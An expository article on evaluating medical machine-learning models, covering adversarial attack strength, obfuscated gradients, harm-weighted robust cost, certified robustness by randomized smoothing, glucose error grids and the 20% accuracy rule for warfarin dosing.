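Liu attacked a questionnaire that chooses each question based on previous answers, then predicts whether a person will die within four years. The questionnaire used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and drew on up to 50 facts from an American health survey. The attacks started with data from 1,000 people whom the model had classified correctly, and 247 medical rules limited the changes.

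| Attack | Average success | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.1% | 0.06 seconds |
| PGD | 44.6% | 0.9 seconds |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53.9% | 18 seconds |
| AutoAttack | 64.7% | 47 seconds |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, which are averages over seven budgets, some of them very large. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would have found about half of the successes that AutoAttack found. Even the slowest attack took less than a minute, so there is little reason to use the weakest one on a model of this size.

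### Weak attacks and hidden gradients

A weak attack is often recognizable from its results. Accuracy may rise as the budget grows, as it did for Gabriel and Yusuf, or an attack with many steps may do less damage than one with a single step. Pal and colleagues compared single-step FGSM with multi-step PGD on three networks and two tasks, and PGD did less damage in three of the six comparisons. For example, DenseNet's AUC on the many-disease task was 0.56 under PGD and 0.52 under FGSM. PGD should normally be at least as strong as FGSM, so its settings were probably poor.

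Another sign is that both foundation models' accuracy on the intensive-care data kept falling as Djilani and colleagues extended the genetic search from 50 rounds to 200. Their main results used 100 rounds, so the figures of about 30% are probably still too high.

Gradient attacks can also fail because the gradient is useless, even though the model is no safer. Suppose the logistic model rounded each input to the nearest whole number before applying its weights. A tiny change would usually leave the rounded number the same, so the gradient would be zero, FGSM would change nothing, and the evaluator would record perfect robustness. But if the first input were 0.6, lowering it by 0.2 would change the rounded value from 1 to 0 and cut the log-odds by 0.8, more than twice the effect of the original attack.

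Researchers call these hidden or obfuscated gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three sources: operations such as rounding that break the gradient, random changes to the input or the network, and long chains of calculation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. Hidden gradients have misled experts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks and found that seven relied on hidden gradients.

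The clearest sign is an output-only attack that succeeds where a white-box attack fails, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can always use the output-only method, so full knowledge should never make an attack less effective. On a dataset of phishing web addresses, Djilani and colleagues found that TabICL had a sensitivity of 82.9% under the gradient attack but only 20.2% once they added the search, so the first figure alone would have overstated the model's robustness.

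Eniolade acknowledges a similar doubt about XGBoost's perfect score. The training may have made the model robust, or the logistic substitute may have pointed the attack in useless directions. Eniolade suggests checking how well the substitute itself predicts. An output-only search on the XGBoost model would be a more direct test. Such a search more than halved the sensitivity of Djilani and colleagues' version.

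No list of warning signs is complete. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that five common signs miss some cases. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the best-known checklist for such tests, warns against following it blindly. It mainly recommends designing attacks around the particular defence, using several different kinds, and confirming that each has run long enough. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) adds that a company can follow most of this advice when testing a closed product in private, though the company may not want to publish the attack settings.

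### Impossible inputs and meaningless budgets

Impossible inputs can make a model look either more fragile or more robust than it is. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a tree model that detects intrusions on computer networks. An output-only attack designed for images changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 into fields that can only be 0 or 1. When the researchers corrected the altered records to obey the rules, the share of changed predictions fell to 42.9%.

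Discarding the impossible records does not solve the problem. Silva and colleagues gave them almost no weight, which cut the 81.8% to 0.12%. Under the unsuitable attacks, the model's robustness score then averaged 83 out of 100, which counts as "very robust", and was 73 in the worst case. Under attacks suited to the data, the worst-case score was 13. These results come from network traffic, but the same could happen with hospital records. If most of the altered records are invalid, the evaluator has learned little about the model and needs a better attack.

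The simplest check is to look at the altered records. In Eniolade's intensive-care test, FGSM changes every input, including age and sex, but a patient's recorded sex cannot change by 0.05 standard deviations. Eniolade's test on breast tumour samples allowed each measurement to change by 0.15 in its original units. The average area of a cell nucleus ranges from about 140 to 2,500, so a change of 0.15 is trivial. Average smoothness ranges from about 0.05 to 0.16, so the same change can make it negative. The logistic model's AUC fell from above 0.99 to almost zero, but this is weak evidence of what a real attacker could do.

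Rules can also be too strict. One of Liu's rules limits systolic blood pressure to 140 mmHg for anyone under 60, which would reject the genuine records of many people with high blood pressure. Evaluators can catch such rules by first running them on untouched records and checking whether any real patients' records fail.

A valid record can still differ too much from the original to be a fair test. Liu scaled every answer from −1 to 1 and used budgets from 0.1 to 2.0. The largest budget allows any answer to become any other, and Liu notes that an age of 20 could become 60 with large budgets. AutoAttack's success rate ranged from 36.5% to 91.1%, and FGSM's from 18.4% to 57.4%. The lowest rates, from the smallest budget, are more useful than the averages, though even that budget moves each answer by 5% of its full range.

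An evaluator should be able to state the budget in clinical units. If systolic blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, a budget of 0.2 standard deviations allows a change of 4 mmHg, which is within the normal variation between readings. If age has a standard deviation of 15 years, the same budget allows a change of three years, which a clerk could catch by checking the date of birth. When a paper gives only a number for ε, readers can't tell whether the altered values would look plausible.

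### Which errors rose

An attack's success rate means little without the model's error rate before the attack. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested seven networks on four sets of medical images. White-box success was 91.5% for FGSM and at least 97.7% for the repeated-step methods, and most transferred attacks succeeded about 81% of the time. But the researchers had not trained the networks on the medical images, and they counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success, even if the network had been wrong before it. On their dataset with nine tissue types, a model that guessed at random would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack. Liu avoided this problem by starting only with people the model had classified correctly.

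Even a properly counted success rate can obscure which kind of error the attacks caused. Only 4.5% of the people in Liu's data died within four years, and the model classified 89% of people correctly. Even if it had identified every death, only about 50 of the 1,000 people attacked would have been among those who died, so nearly all the successful attacks must have been false alarms about people who survived. The 64.7% average is therefore almost no guide to how easily an attacker could hide a high-risk patient.

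Gabriel and Yusuf did report results for each class, with 50 images in each.

| True condition | Correct before attack | Correct after attack |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 50 | 36 |
| Other pneumonia | 45 | 35 |
| Normal | 39 | 21 |

The fall was largest for normal lungs, and the model labelled 24 of the 50 as pneumonia other than COVID-19. It missed 14 COVID-19 cases, calling 13 of them another pneumonia and one normal. All 14 mistakes could spread the infection in a clinic that isolates COVID-19 patients, but 13 of those patients would still see a doctor in a clinic that refers everyone with suspected pneumonia. The attack was also designed to produce any wrong label, whereas someone who wanted sick patients sent home would have aimed for "normal" every time.

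## Scoring attacks by the harm they cause

To score an attack by harm, an evaluator applies the weights used for ordinary errors to the errors a model makes under attack.

### Robust cost and robust net benefit

Robust cost is the total harm-weighted cost of a model's errors when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each patient's data:

robust cost = Σ max C(y, f(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

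C(y, k) is the harm of predicting k when the truth is y. The sum runs over all patients, and the maximum is over every change within the budget. For a patient record, that means every valid record the attacker could submit.

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A miss counts as 9 units of harm and a false alarm as 1. On untouched data, model A's errors add up to 270 units of harm and model B's to 315. Now suppose an attacker can alter every record.

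| Strategy | Misses | False alarms | Robust accuracy | Robust cost | Robust net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 260 | 70% | 620 | 0.031 |
| Model B | 90 | 210 | 70% | 1,020 | −0.013 |
| Treat none | 100 | 0 | 90% | 900 | 0 |

The two models have the same robust accuracy, but B does far more harm. If all of a clinic's records were under attack, it would do less harm by ignoring B and treating no one. Treating everyone would also result in a total harm of 900. An attacker can't change either of these baselines, because neither uses the patient's data.

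Robust net benefit is the usual formula with the counts under attack:

robust net benefit = TP_adv/n − (FP_adv/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t).

TP_adv is the number of sick patients the model flags no matter what the attacker does, and FP_adv is the number of healthy patients the attacker can get flagged. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calls a model clinically harmful if, at some threshold, its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. By that standard, B is harmful under attack at the 10% threshold, although it was useful on untouched data. To draw a robust decision curve, an evaluator has to repeat the attack at each threshold, because a change that brings a patient's predicted risk below 10% may not bring it below 5%.

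*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) points out that two models can have the same net benefit with different numbers of true and false positives. Reporting the misses and false alarms under attack alongside net benefit is therefore useful, because readers can then apply their own weights. Under this attack, A has 50 fewer misses than B and 50 more false alarms, so it is better for anyone who thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm. On untouched data, A is better only for people who think a miss is worse than 6.75 false alarms.

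An attack can miss harmful changes, so the harm it causes is only a lower limit on the worst-case harm. A certificate, which is a proof that no change within the budget can cause a given error, provides an upper limit.

### What the attacker wants and how many records they can alter

Few attackers could alter every record. The table shows what happens if the attacker can alter only 50.

| Records altered | Cost of model A | Cost of model B |
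|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 315 |
| 50, healthy patients only | 320 | 365 |
| 50, chosen to do the most harm | 560 | 765 |
| All | 620 | 1,020 |

An attacker who wants to do harm targets sick patients first, because each miss adds 9 to the harm score and each false alarm adds 1. The attacker can make Model A miss only 30 more sick patients, so the other 20 of the 50 changes cause false alarms and the score rises by 30 × 9 + 20 = 290. Model B can be made to miss 60 more, so all 50 changes cause misses and the score rises by 50 × 9 = 450. An attacker who alters only healthy patients' records, such as a billing fraudster, adds just 50 to either model's score.

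Each attack adds 50 errors, so accuracy falls by five percentage points whichever patients are affected, to 76% for A and 87.5% for B. This makes B look like the safer model. B becomes worse than no model only once the attacker has caused at least 106 errors (60 misses and 46 false alarms), so no attack on 50 records is enough.

The weights may need to change under attack. A false alarm usually does little harm because a doctor looks again and finds nothing wrong. But a doctor who caused the false alarm to commit fraud will not correct it, and may operate. An evaluator who tests for billing fraud should weight a false alarm by the harm of the needless operation.

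The harm an attack causes also depends on how common the disease is. After attacking their chest X-ray model, Gabriel and Yusuf considered false alarms on healthy patients the most worrying errors, because unneeded treatment could overwhelm a small clinic. In their sample of 50 healthy patients and 50 with COVID-19, the attack added 18 false alarms and 14 missed cases, so the false alarms did more harm in total only if a miss was less than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. But in a clinic where 10% of patients had COVID-19 and the rest were healthy, the same error rates would add 324 false alarms and 28 misses per 1,000 patients. The false alarms would then do more harm if a miss was less than about 11.6 times as bad, which includes the weight of 9 used for models A and B.

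Overall accuracy can also hide damage to the class that matters most. If a tumour fills only a small part of an image, a model can misclassify most of the tumour and still label nearly all of the image correctly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked models that classify tissue in images of the brain and bile duct. Their attack made only small changes to the images, but it worsened the classification of tumour regions more than earlier attacks did.

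### Training against the costliest errors

In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) defined a version of robust cost and trained neural networks to reduce it. They built on a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that certifies a network without searching for attacks. The outputs the network could produce for inputs within the budget form a complicated shape, so the method encloses them in a simpler, larger one. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the larger shape, no attack within the budget can succeed. Otherwise, the input might still be safe, so the method can overstate the danger but never understates it.

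Wong and Kolter's training treats all errors alike. Zhang and Evans instead penalized each error that the calculation could not rule out in proportion to its cost:

training loss = ordinary loss + α × cost-weighted penalty.

The constant α sets how much ordinary accuracy the developer will risk for robustness.

One experiment on handwritten digits modelled a forger who wants a machine to misread the amount on a cheque. Only misreading a digit as a larger one had a cost, equal to the square of the difference, so reading 1 as 9 cost 64 and reading 1 as 2 cost 1. A network trained to resist all errors equally had a robust cost of 2.245 per image, and training weighted by these costs cut it to 0.947. The ordinary error rate hardly changed, at 3.47% compared with 3.39%. When only misreading a digit as a smaller one had a cost, the robust cost fell from 3.344 to 1.549. In a test on photographs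 of vehicles, mistaking a vehicle for an animal cost ten times as much as mistaking it for another vehicle, and the robust cost fell from 4.183 to 3.095.

The training helped most when few kinds of error mattered. The share of images without a certificate fell from 10.1% to 1.0% when the only error that mattered was reading a 4 as a 9, but only from 14.5% to 10.0% when every error on an odd digit mattered equally. A network that has to avoid fewer kinds of error can use more of its capacity to avoid each one. A model that only separates sick patients from healthy ones would benefit less from the training, because both of its possible errors do harm.

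Zhang and Evans's robust cost differs from the definition above when there are more than two classes. For each image, it adds up the harm of every wrong answer that the calculation can't rule out. If an attacker could make the model label a melanoma as a benign mole (harm 10) or as another skin cancer (harm 2), the robust cost would be 12. But the model gives only one answer, so the harm from the worst attack would be 10.

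Zhang and Evans acknowledged that their method was limited to "toy models and simple attack norms". Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, added a cost matrix to adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples. This protects chosen classes without the heavy calculation, but it provides no guarantee against a stronger attack, and the model may become less accurate on other classes.

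Training on attacked images can also reduce dangerous errors when there is no attacker. Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, trained a network to recognize 20 medicines from photographs of pills, so that a pharmacy could check what it had dispensed. A pharmacist gave the most dangerous confusions a harm score of 8 or 10 and all others a score of 1. Giving dangerous errors more weight in training did little, because the network made hardly any errors on its training images. The researchers therefore altered training images to look like medicines that would be dangerous to confuse with the ones shown, and trained the network to classify the altered images correctly. On new, unaltered images, the total harm score fell from 36 to 18 and accuracy stayed at about 99.7%. The drop came from only two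 fewer dangerous errors, so the result needs repeating on a larger test.

### Attacks that aim for the highest cost

In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019), Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack studied how an attacker would exploit unequal penalties for errors. They used 50,000 everyday photographs in 1,000 classes and labelled 100 of the classes "sensitive", by analogy with malignant tumours among benign ones. Mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one carried a penalty of 200, the reverse carried a penalty of 5, and confusing two classes in the same group carried a penalty of 1 or 2. The network had already been trained on attacked images.

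A model can use its estimated probabilities to choose either the most likely class or the class with the lowest expected cost. With two classes, the second rule is the same as using the threshold probability. Hartnett and colleagues tested both rules against ten-step PGD attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy, most likely class | Average cost | Accuracy, lowest-cost class | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
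| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Towards a random wrong class | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Towards a costly wrong class | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Towards the highest expected cost | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

The attack in the last row did the most harm under both rules but reduced accuracy the least, so an evaluator who judged attacks by accuracy would have ranked it weakest.

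The attack makes the expected harm of the model's best option as high as possible. Suppose a miss does 9 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. At a predicted risk of 1%, doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.09. At 10%, acting and not acting both have an expected harm of 0.9, the highest the better option can reach. The attack therefore pushes every patient's predicted risk towards this 10% threshold, and it doesn't need to know who is sick. An attacker who does know could do more harm by pushing each patient's predicted risk to the wrong side of the threshold, if the attack were strong enough. When Hartnett and colleagues allowed more steps, the attack's lead over the others shrank against the rule that chooses the option with the least expected harm.

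Choosing the lowest-cost class reduced the average cost of the worst attack from 13.94 to 3.50 without new training, but it also lowered accuracy, even on untouched images. The benefit depended on the network's earlier training, since Zhang and Evans found that ordinary cost-sensitive models without it were ineffective against attacks.

Hartnett and colleagues chose the error weights largely arbitrarily and assumed that the attacker knew them. When the ratio between weights is as high as 200 to 5, caution easily reduces the measured harm. They also assigned classes to the sensitive group at random, whereas in medicine a dangerous lesion often looks like a harmless one. The ranking of the attacks is therefore a better guide for a hospital than the size of the reduction in harm.

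### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks than Wong and Kolter's original method. It works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy.
2. Run the model on all the copies and count its answers.
3. Use the most common answer as the prediction.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains why this helps. A tiny change to an input can completely change the original model's answer. But the noisy copies are spread over a wide area around the input, and a tiny change moves that area only slightly, so it can't change the vote much.

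Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far an attacker would have to go to change the winner. The certified radius is

(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

p_A is the winning class's share of the vote and p_B is the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.80 becomes 0.84. The radius is a distance, found by squaring the change to each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root.

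Nobody can measure the exact shares, so the calculation uses a cautious low estimate of p_A and a cautious high estimate of p_B. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated confidence. At 99.9% confidence for each patient, up to about one certificate in 1,000 could be wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the estimates usually need tens of thousands of copies per input, and proposes a shortcut that cuts the computation for certification nearly tenfold.

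### Counting only the dangerous errors

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted the certificate to errors that differ in harm. They kept the formula but took p_B only from the classes that would be dangerous errors for the patient. For example, with σ = 0.5, the votes for a patient might be 0.80 for the correct diagnosis, 0.15 for a harmless error and 0.05 for a dangerous one, so p_B would be 0.05.

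| Guarantee | Calculation | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| No error of any kind | 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04) | 0.47 |
| No dangerous error | 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.64) | 0.62 |

Both rows use the same model and votes. The second radius is larger because it leaves out an error that doesn't matter.

If the harmless error would lead to the same treatment as the correct diagnosis, a clinic could merge the two classes before the vote. The merged class would have 0.95 of the vote, and the radius would rise to 0.82. The clinic would lose the distinction between the two diagnoses but would have a stronger guarantee about the decision to treat.

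With only two classes, the single wrong answer is also the runner-up, so Xin and colleagues' radius is the same as the standard one. Any improvement in a two-class model must come from training. Their training method, Margin-CS, adds a penalty when a patient's radius is too small, and the penalty is larger for more harmful errors.

Giving the penalties more weight lowers overall accuracy. Xin and colleagues raised the weight from 1 to 6 in a test on small photographs in which errors on cats were treated as the harmful ones. The share of cat images with a sufficient certificate rose from 22% to 81%, but accuracy over all the images fell from 69% to 58%. They chose a weight of 3 as a compromise.

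### Results on skin lesions

Xin and colleagues also tested their method on HAM10k, a set of 10,015 images of pigmented skin lesions, which they divided into benign and malignant. They weighted a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. They chose this ratio themselves rather than deriving it from the views of patients or dermatologists.

In the table, recall means sensitivity. Certified robustness is the share of malignant lesions that the model finds and would still find after any change to the input within a distance of 0.5. MACER was the best of the standard methods, which weight all errors equally. The calculations in the last two rows use the proportion of lesions that were malignant, which the published figures imply was about 17%.

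| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Certified robustness | Certified robust cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.66 |
| Gaussian noise | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 1.56 |
| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% | 1.41 |
| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% | 1.17 |
| Refer no one | 83% | 0% | 0% | 1.7 |
| Refer everyone | 17% | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |

Margin-CS certified 34.4% of malignant lesions, compared with 21.1% for MACER, with no loss of accuracy. Because there were only two classes, the whole gain came from training. The gain would not have shown up in accuracy, since all four models were about as accurate as a model that labels every lesion benign.

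Margin-CS still missed 58.7% of malignant lesions before any attack. A plain classifier without smoothing found 39.3%, so the new training mostly regained what smoothing had lost. (Xin and colleagues also report a precision of 3.4% for the plain classifier, meaning that only 3.4% of the lesions it flagged were malignant. That can't be right, because a model with this recall would have a precision of about 7% even if it flagged every benign lesion.)

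At the researchers' cost ratio, referring every patient would do less harm than using the model. Margin-CS has an average error cost of about 1.1 per image on untouched images, and its certified robust cost is 1.17. The true robust cost lies between those figures, and both are well above the 0.83 for referring everyone. Based on the certified figures, using the model under attack does less harm than referring everyone only if a miss counts for fewer than about seven false alarms.

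Recall is poor partly because smoothing returns the model's most common answer across noisy copies of an image. A lesion that looks malignant in 40% of the copies is classified as benign, although weighting a missed cancer 10 times as heavily as a false alarm implies acting on a risk of about 9%. With two classes, the standard radius is σ × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(0.5)], and a developer could replace the 0.5 with a lower cutoff. At a cutoff of 10%, the model would flag this lesion, and no change smaller than 0.51 could hide it. However, the lower cutoff would shrink the certified radii for benign lesions. The share of copies classified as malignant is also not a calibrated risk, so the developer would need to choose the cutoff using real patients' outcomes.

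*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proved that smoothing can shrink the range of inputs that a model assigns to a class, which makes accuracy uneven between classes. Training with noise does not necessarily solve this. The work did not concern skin lesions, but the effect might help explain why SmoothMix found fewer than 1% of the malignant ones. An evaluator should therefore check recall before and after smoothing, even if overall accuracy hasn't changed.

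### How much a certificate covers

The distance of 0.5 in the skin-lesion test is very small. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size Xin and colleagues give, contains about 268,000 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who spread a distance of 0.5 evenly could change each value by only 0.001. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues attacked skin photographs with an allowed change of up to 0.02 per value, which could add up to a distance of about 10 on an image of this size. The certificate doesn't cover attacks that large, so an evaluator still has to run them.

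Certificates can also protect the wrong patients if the cost matrix reflects only one kind of attacker. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents a network for cases where attackers want only false negatives, as when a spammer wants an email to pass a filter. The network certifies one sensitive class and needs no random noise. In medicine, it would help protect patients from someone trying to hide a cancer, but it would not protect healthy patients from a fraudulent surgeon who wants false positives.

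Certifying that an attack can't change a model's predicted class doesn't guarantee that it can't change the predicted risk. An attacker might lower a patient's predicted risk from 45% to 12%. The model's advice at a 10% threshold would stay the same, but a patient with a personal threshold of 20% would now decline treatment. *CalCErt* (2026) takes a first step towards certifying that a medical image model's stated confidence stays calibrated under attack, a problem it describes as unexplored in medical imaging.

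## Scoring dose errors by danger

A cost matrix works when a model chooses between a few classes. A dose can be too high or too low by any amount, so developers usually report an average error, which can hide fatal errors.

Suppose a woman with diabetes adjusts her insulin to her glucose readings. One unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, and she aims for 120. If her true glucose is 70 and the meter shows 180, she takes 1.2 units, enough to lower her glucose by 60. That would leave her at 10 mg/dL. Her body would release some stored sugar, but she could still have a seizure or lose consciousness. If her true glucose is 180 and the meter shows 70, she eats some sugar and her glucose rises to perhaps 230. That is unhealthy if it happens often but rarely an emergency. Both readings are wrong by 110 mg/dL, so they contribute equally to an average error.

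Errors of the same percentage can differ in danger. A true glucose level of 60 mg/dL read as 75 and a true 140 read as 175 are both 25% too high. The first error hides low blood sugar that needs immediate treatment, while 140 and 175 are both within the usual target range. Small errors matter more when a pump sets the dose automatically. Torimoto and Okada (2026) warn in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* that an error of 15 to 20 mg/dL can then lead to too much insulin or a missed episode of low blood sugar.

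### The Clarke and Parkes grids

An error grid is a chart with the true glucose along the bottom and the measured glucose up the side. Clinicians divide it into zones by how dangerous it would be to act on the measurement. The same chart can score a forecast, with the predicted glucose in place of the measured one.

William Clarke and four colleagues at the University of Virginia published the original grid in *Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose* (1987). They assumed that patients aim for 70 to 180 mg/dL and correct anything outside that range. Benesch (2017), in *Error Grid Analysis*, describes the five zones that followed from this:

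- **Zone A:** the reading is within 20% of the true value, or both are below 70. The patient makes the right decision.
- **Zone B:** the reading is more than 20% off, but the resulting decision does little harm.
- **Zone C:** the patient overcorrects a glucose level that was acceptable.
- **Zone D:** the patient fails to correct a level that needed it.
- **Zone E:** the patient does the opposite of what was needed, such as taking insulin for low blood sugar.

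Here are three readings on the Clarke grid, each 50 mg/dL too high.

| True glucose | Reading | Zone | What the patient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 350 | A | Takes insulin, as she should |
| 120 | 170 | B | Nothing, as she should |
| 60 | 110 | D | Nothing, although she needs sugar |

The Clarke grid still doesn't separate the two errors that began this section. If we move them slightly off the zone borders, to a true 65 read as 185 and a true 185 read as 65, the grid puts both in zone E, although the falsely high reading is more dangerous.

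Critics also objected that five people from one university had drawn the grid, that it did not distinguish type 1 from type 2 diabetes, and that the assigned danger jumped at some zone borders. A true value of 71 read as 179 is in zone B, but a true value of 69 read as 181 is in zone E, so changing each value by two points moves the error from a harmless zone to the most dangerous one.

Joan Parkes and three colleagues therefore asked 100 physicians at a 1994 diabetes meeting to assign errors to five levels of risk, once for each type of diabetes. The researchers averaged the answers and smoothed the borders so that risk rises through the zones in order. In 2000 they published two grids, which were very similar. Neither has a zone E for falsely low readings, so the Parkes grids treat a falsely high reading as the worse mistake.

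### The surveillance grid and its successor

By 2014 patients had newer insulins, and doctors were more worried about low blood sugar. *The surveillance error grid* (2014) describes the older grids as based on outdated practice. The FDA had also asked for a way to judge how dangerous a faulty meter was when a manufacturer recalled it.

Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton (2014), in *Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis*, explain how the new grid was derived from the answers of 206 clinicians. Each clinician considered two of four typical patients and chose the glucose ranges that called for each of five actions: emergency treatment for low glucose, sugar by mouth, doing nothing, insulin (or exercise and less food), and emergency treatment for high glucose. The clinician then rated the risk of the patient acting on a wrong reading rather than the true value, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme).

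The answers differed little between the four patients, so the researchers pooled all 412 sets. They averaged the ratings for every pair of true and measured values from 20 to 600 mg/dL, which gave 337,561 risk scores. Risk on this grid rises almost continuously, rather than in a few large steps as on the Clarke and Parkes grids, so using it requires software.

Neither the surveillance grid nor earlier grids had become an agreed standard for continuous sensors, which report a trend as well as a level. For *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (2024), 89 experts replaced the blurred borders with straight lines and defined five zones, A to E, for both finger-prick meters and continuous sensors. In data from 18 meters, 2.6% of readings moved from zone A to zone B and the same share moved the other way, so the simpler borders had little overall effect.

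The experts also drew up a chart for glucose trends. According to Healio's *New error grid better tailored to assess CGM accuracy* (2025), a sensor that greatly understates how fast glucose is rising poses a high risk, and one that greatly overstates it poses an extreme risk, because the patient may take insulin for a rise that isn't happening.

### What a grid score can hide

Manufacturers often report the share of readings in zone A, but a reader can roughly work out this figure from the average relative error. On the 2024 grid, 90% of readings in zone A corresponds to an average relative error of about 10%, and each further percentage point in zone A goes with a fall of about a third of a point in the average error. The grid is more useful for identifying readings in zones C, D and E, which the average error doesn't reveal.

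Developers often merge zones A and B too. *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation* describes a model that estimates glucose from light and electrical signals at the skin. Of the model's estimates, 99.1% fell in zones A and B of the Clarke grid, 0.9% in D, and none in C or E. The zone D errors came at very low and very high glucose, where the training data were sparse. If 3% of readings were at those extremes, the model would have failed on 30% of the readings that mattered most. The researchers also split the data by reading, not by person, and had not yet run the grid test on people left out of the training data.

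A grid can also supply a harm-weighted average. *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* scores a forecasting model by

average risk = (1/T) × Σ e(y, ŷ),

where y is the true glucose, ŷ is the forecast, e is the surveillance grid's risk from 0 to 4, and T is the number of forecasts. This is better than an average in mg/dL because it depends on what the patient would do. But it turns the clinicians' labels into severity weights that nobody chose. An "extreme" error scores 4 and a "slight" one scores 1, so five slight errors count for more than one that could kill. A model with one extreme error in 1,000 forecasts would average 0.004, and a model with ten slight errors would average 0.010 and look worse.

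Kovatchev and colleagues simulated 3,334 readings from a glucose meter that only just met the international standard, which requires 95% of readings to be within 15 mg/dL of the true value below 100 mg/dL, or within 15% above it. Of these readings, 96.8% carried no risk, but one falsely high reading carried a "great" risk. For someone who tests four times a day, that is about one such reading every two years. They recommended that regulators treat any reading with great or extreme risk as a failure and examine it individually.

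Errors that are too high and errors that are too low should also be counted separately. *Machine learning-based glucose prediction* tested forecasts in people with type 2 diabetes and rated over 99.9% of the 15-minute forecasts and 98.4% to 99.2% of the one-hour forecasts as clinically safe. In one analysis on the Parkes grid, 11.8% of forecasts were outside zone A because they were too low and 4.2% because they were too high. The researchers considered this safer than the reverse. A model with the two figures swapped would have the same share in zone A but would put more patients at risk of an insulin overdose.

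Clinicians defined all these zones with particular patients in mind. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* notes that nobody has developed a grid for newborns. *The hypoglycaemia error grid* describes one for children with congenital hyperinsulinism, whose bodies produce too much insulin. British specialists set its limit for low glucose at 63 mg/dL instead of 70 and rated how dangerous each mismatch would be for these children. An evaluator who used an adult diabetes grid would be scoring errors by their effect on treatment decisions that do not apply to these patients.

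### Warfarin and the 20% rule

Warfarin prevents strokes but can cause bleeding, and the right dose varies several-fold between people, partly for genetic reasons. Researchers usually judge a dosing model by the share of patients whose predicted dose is within 20% of the stable dose that doctors eventually reached. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose* justifies the 20% as a clinically relevant difference of 1 mg a day, but 20% equals 1 mg only for someone who needs 5 mg a day.

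The measure hides who gets the wrong dose. *A Pharmacogenetics-Based Warfarin Maintenance Dosing Algorithm from Northern Chinese Patients* reports these results by the dose patients needed:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Predicted dose within 20% | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose (under 2 mg a day) | 13.1% | 19.4% | Too high, in 71.8% |
| Intermediate dose | 70.1% | 66.8% | Not stated |
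| High dose | 16.8% | 43.9% | Too low, in 56.1% |

Together these figures imply that about 57% of all patients had a prediction within 20%, but this overall figure doesn't show that the model would overdose nearly three-quarters of the most sensitive patients. Other models have the same problem. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* found that all nine got at least 55% of intermediate-dose patients within 20%, but the best managed only 24% of low-dose patients and 39% of high-dose patients.

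A likely cause is that developers train such models to minimize average error. When the available facts explain only part of the variation in dose, the predictions with the smallest average error stay close to the middle. Patients who need little warfarin then get too much, and patients who need a lot get too little.

The 20% rule also does not account for the size of an error. For a patient who needs 1.5 mg a day, predictions of 1.9 mg and 6 mg both count as one failure, although 6 mg is four times the right dose. An evaluator can easily fix this by reporting separate counts, for each group of patients, of overdoses, underdoses, and doses more than double or less than half the right one.

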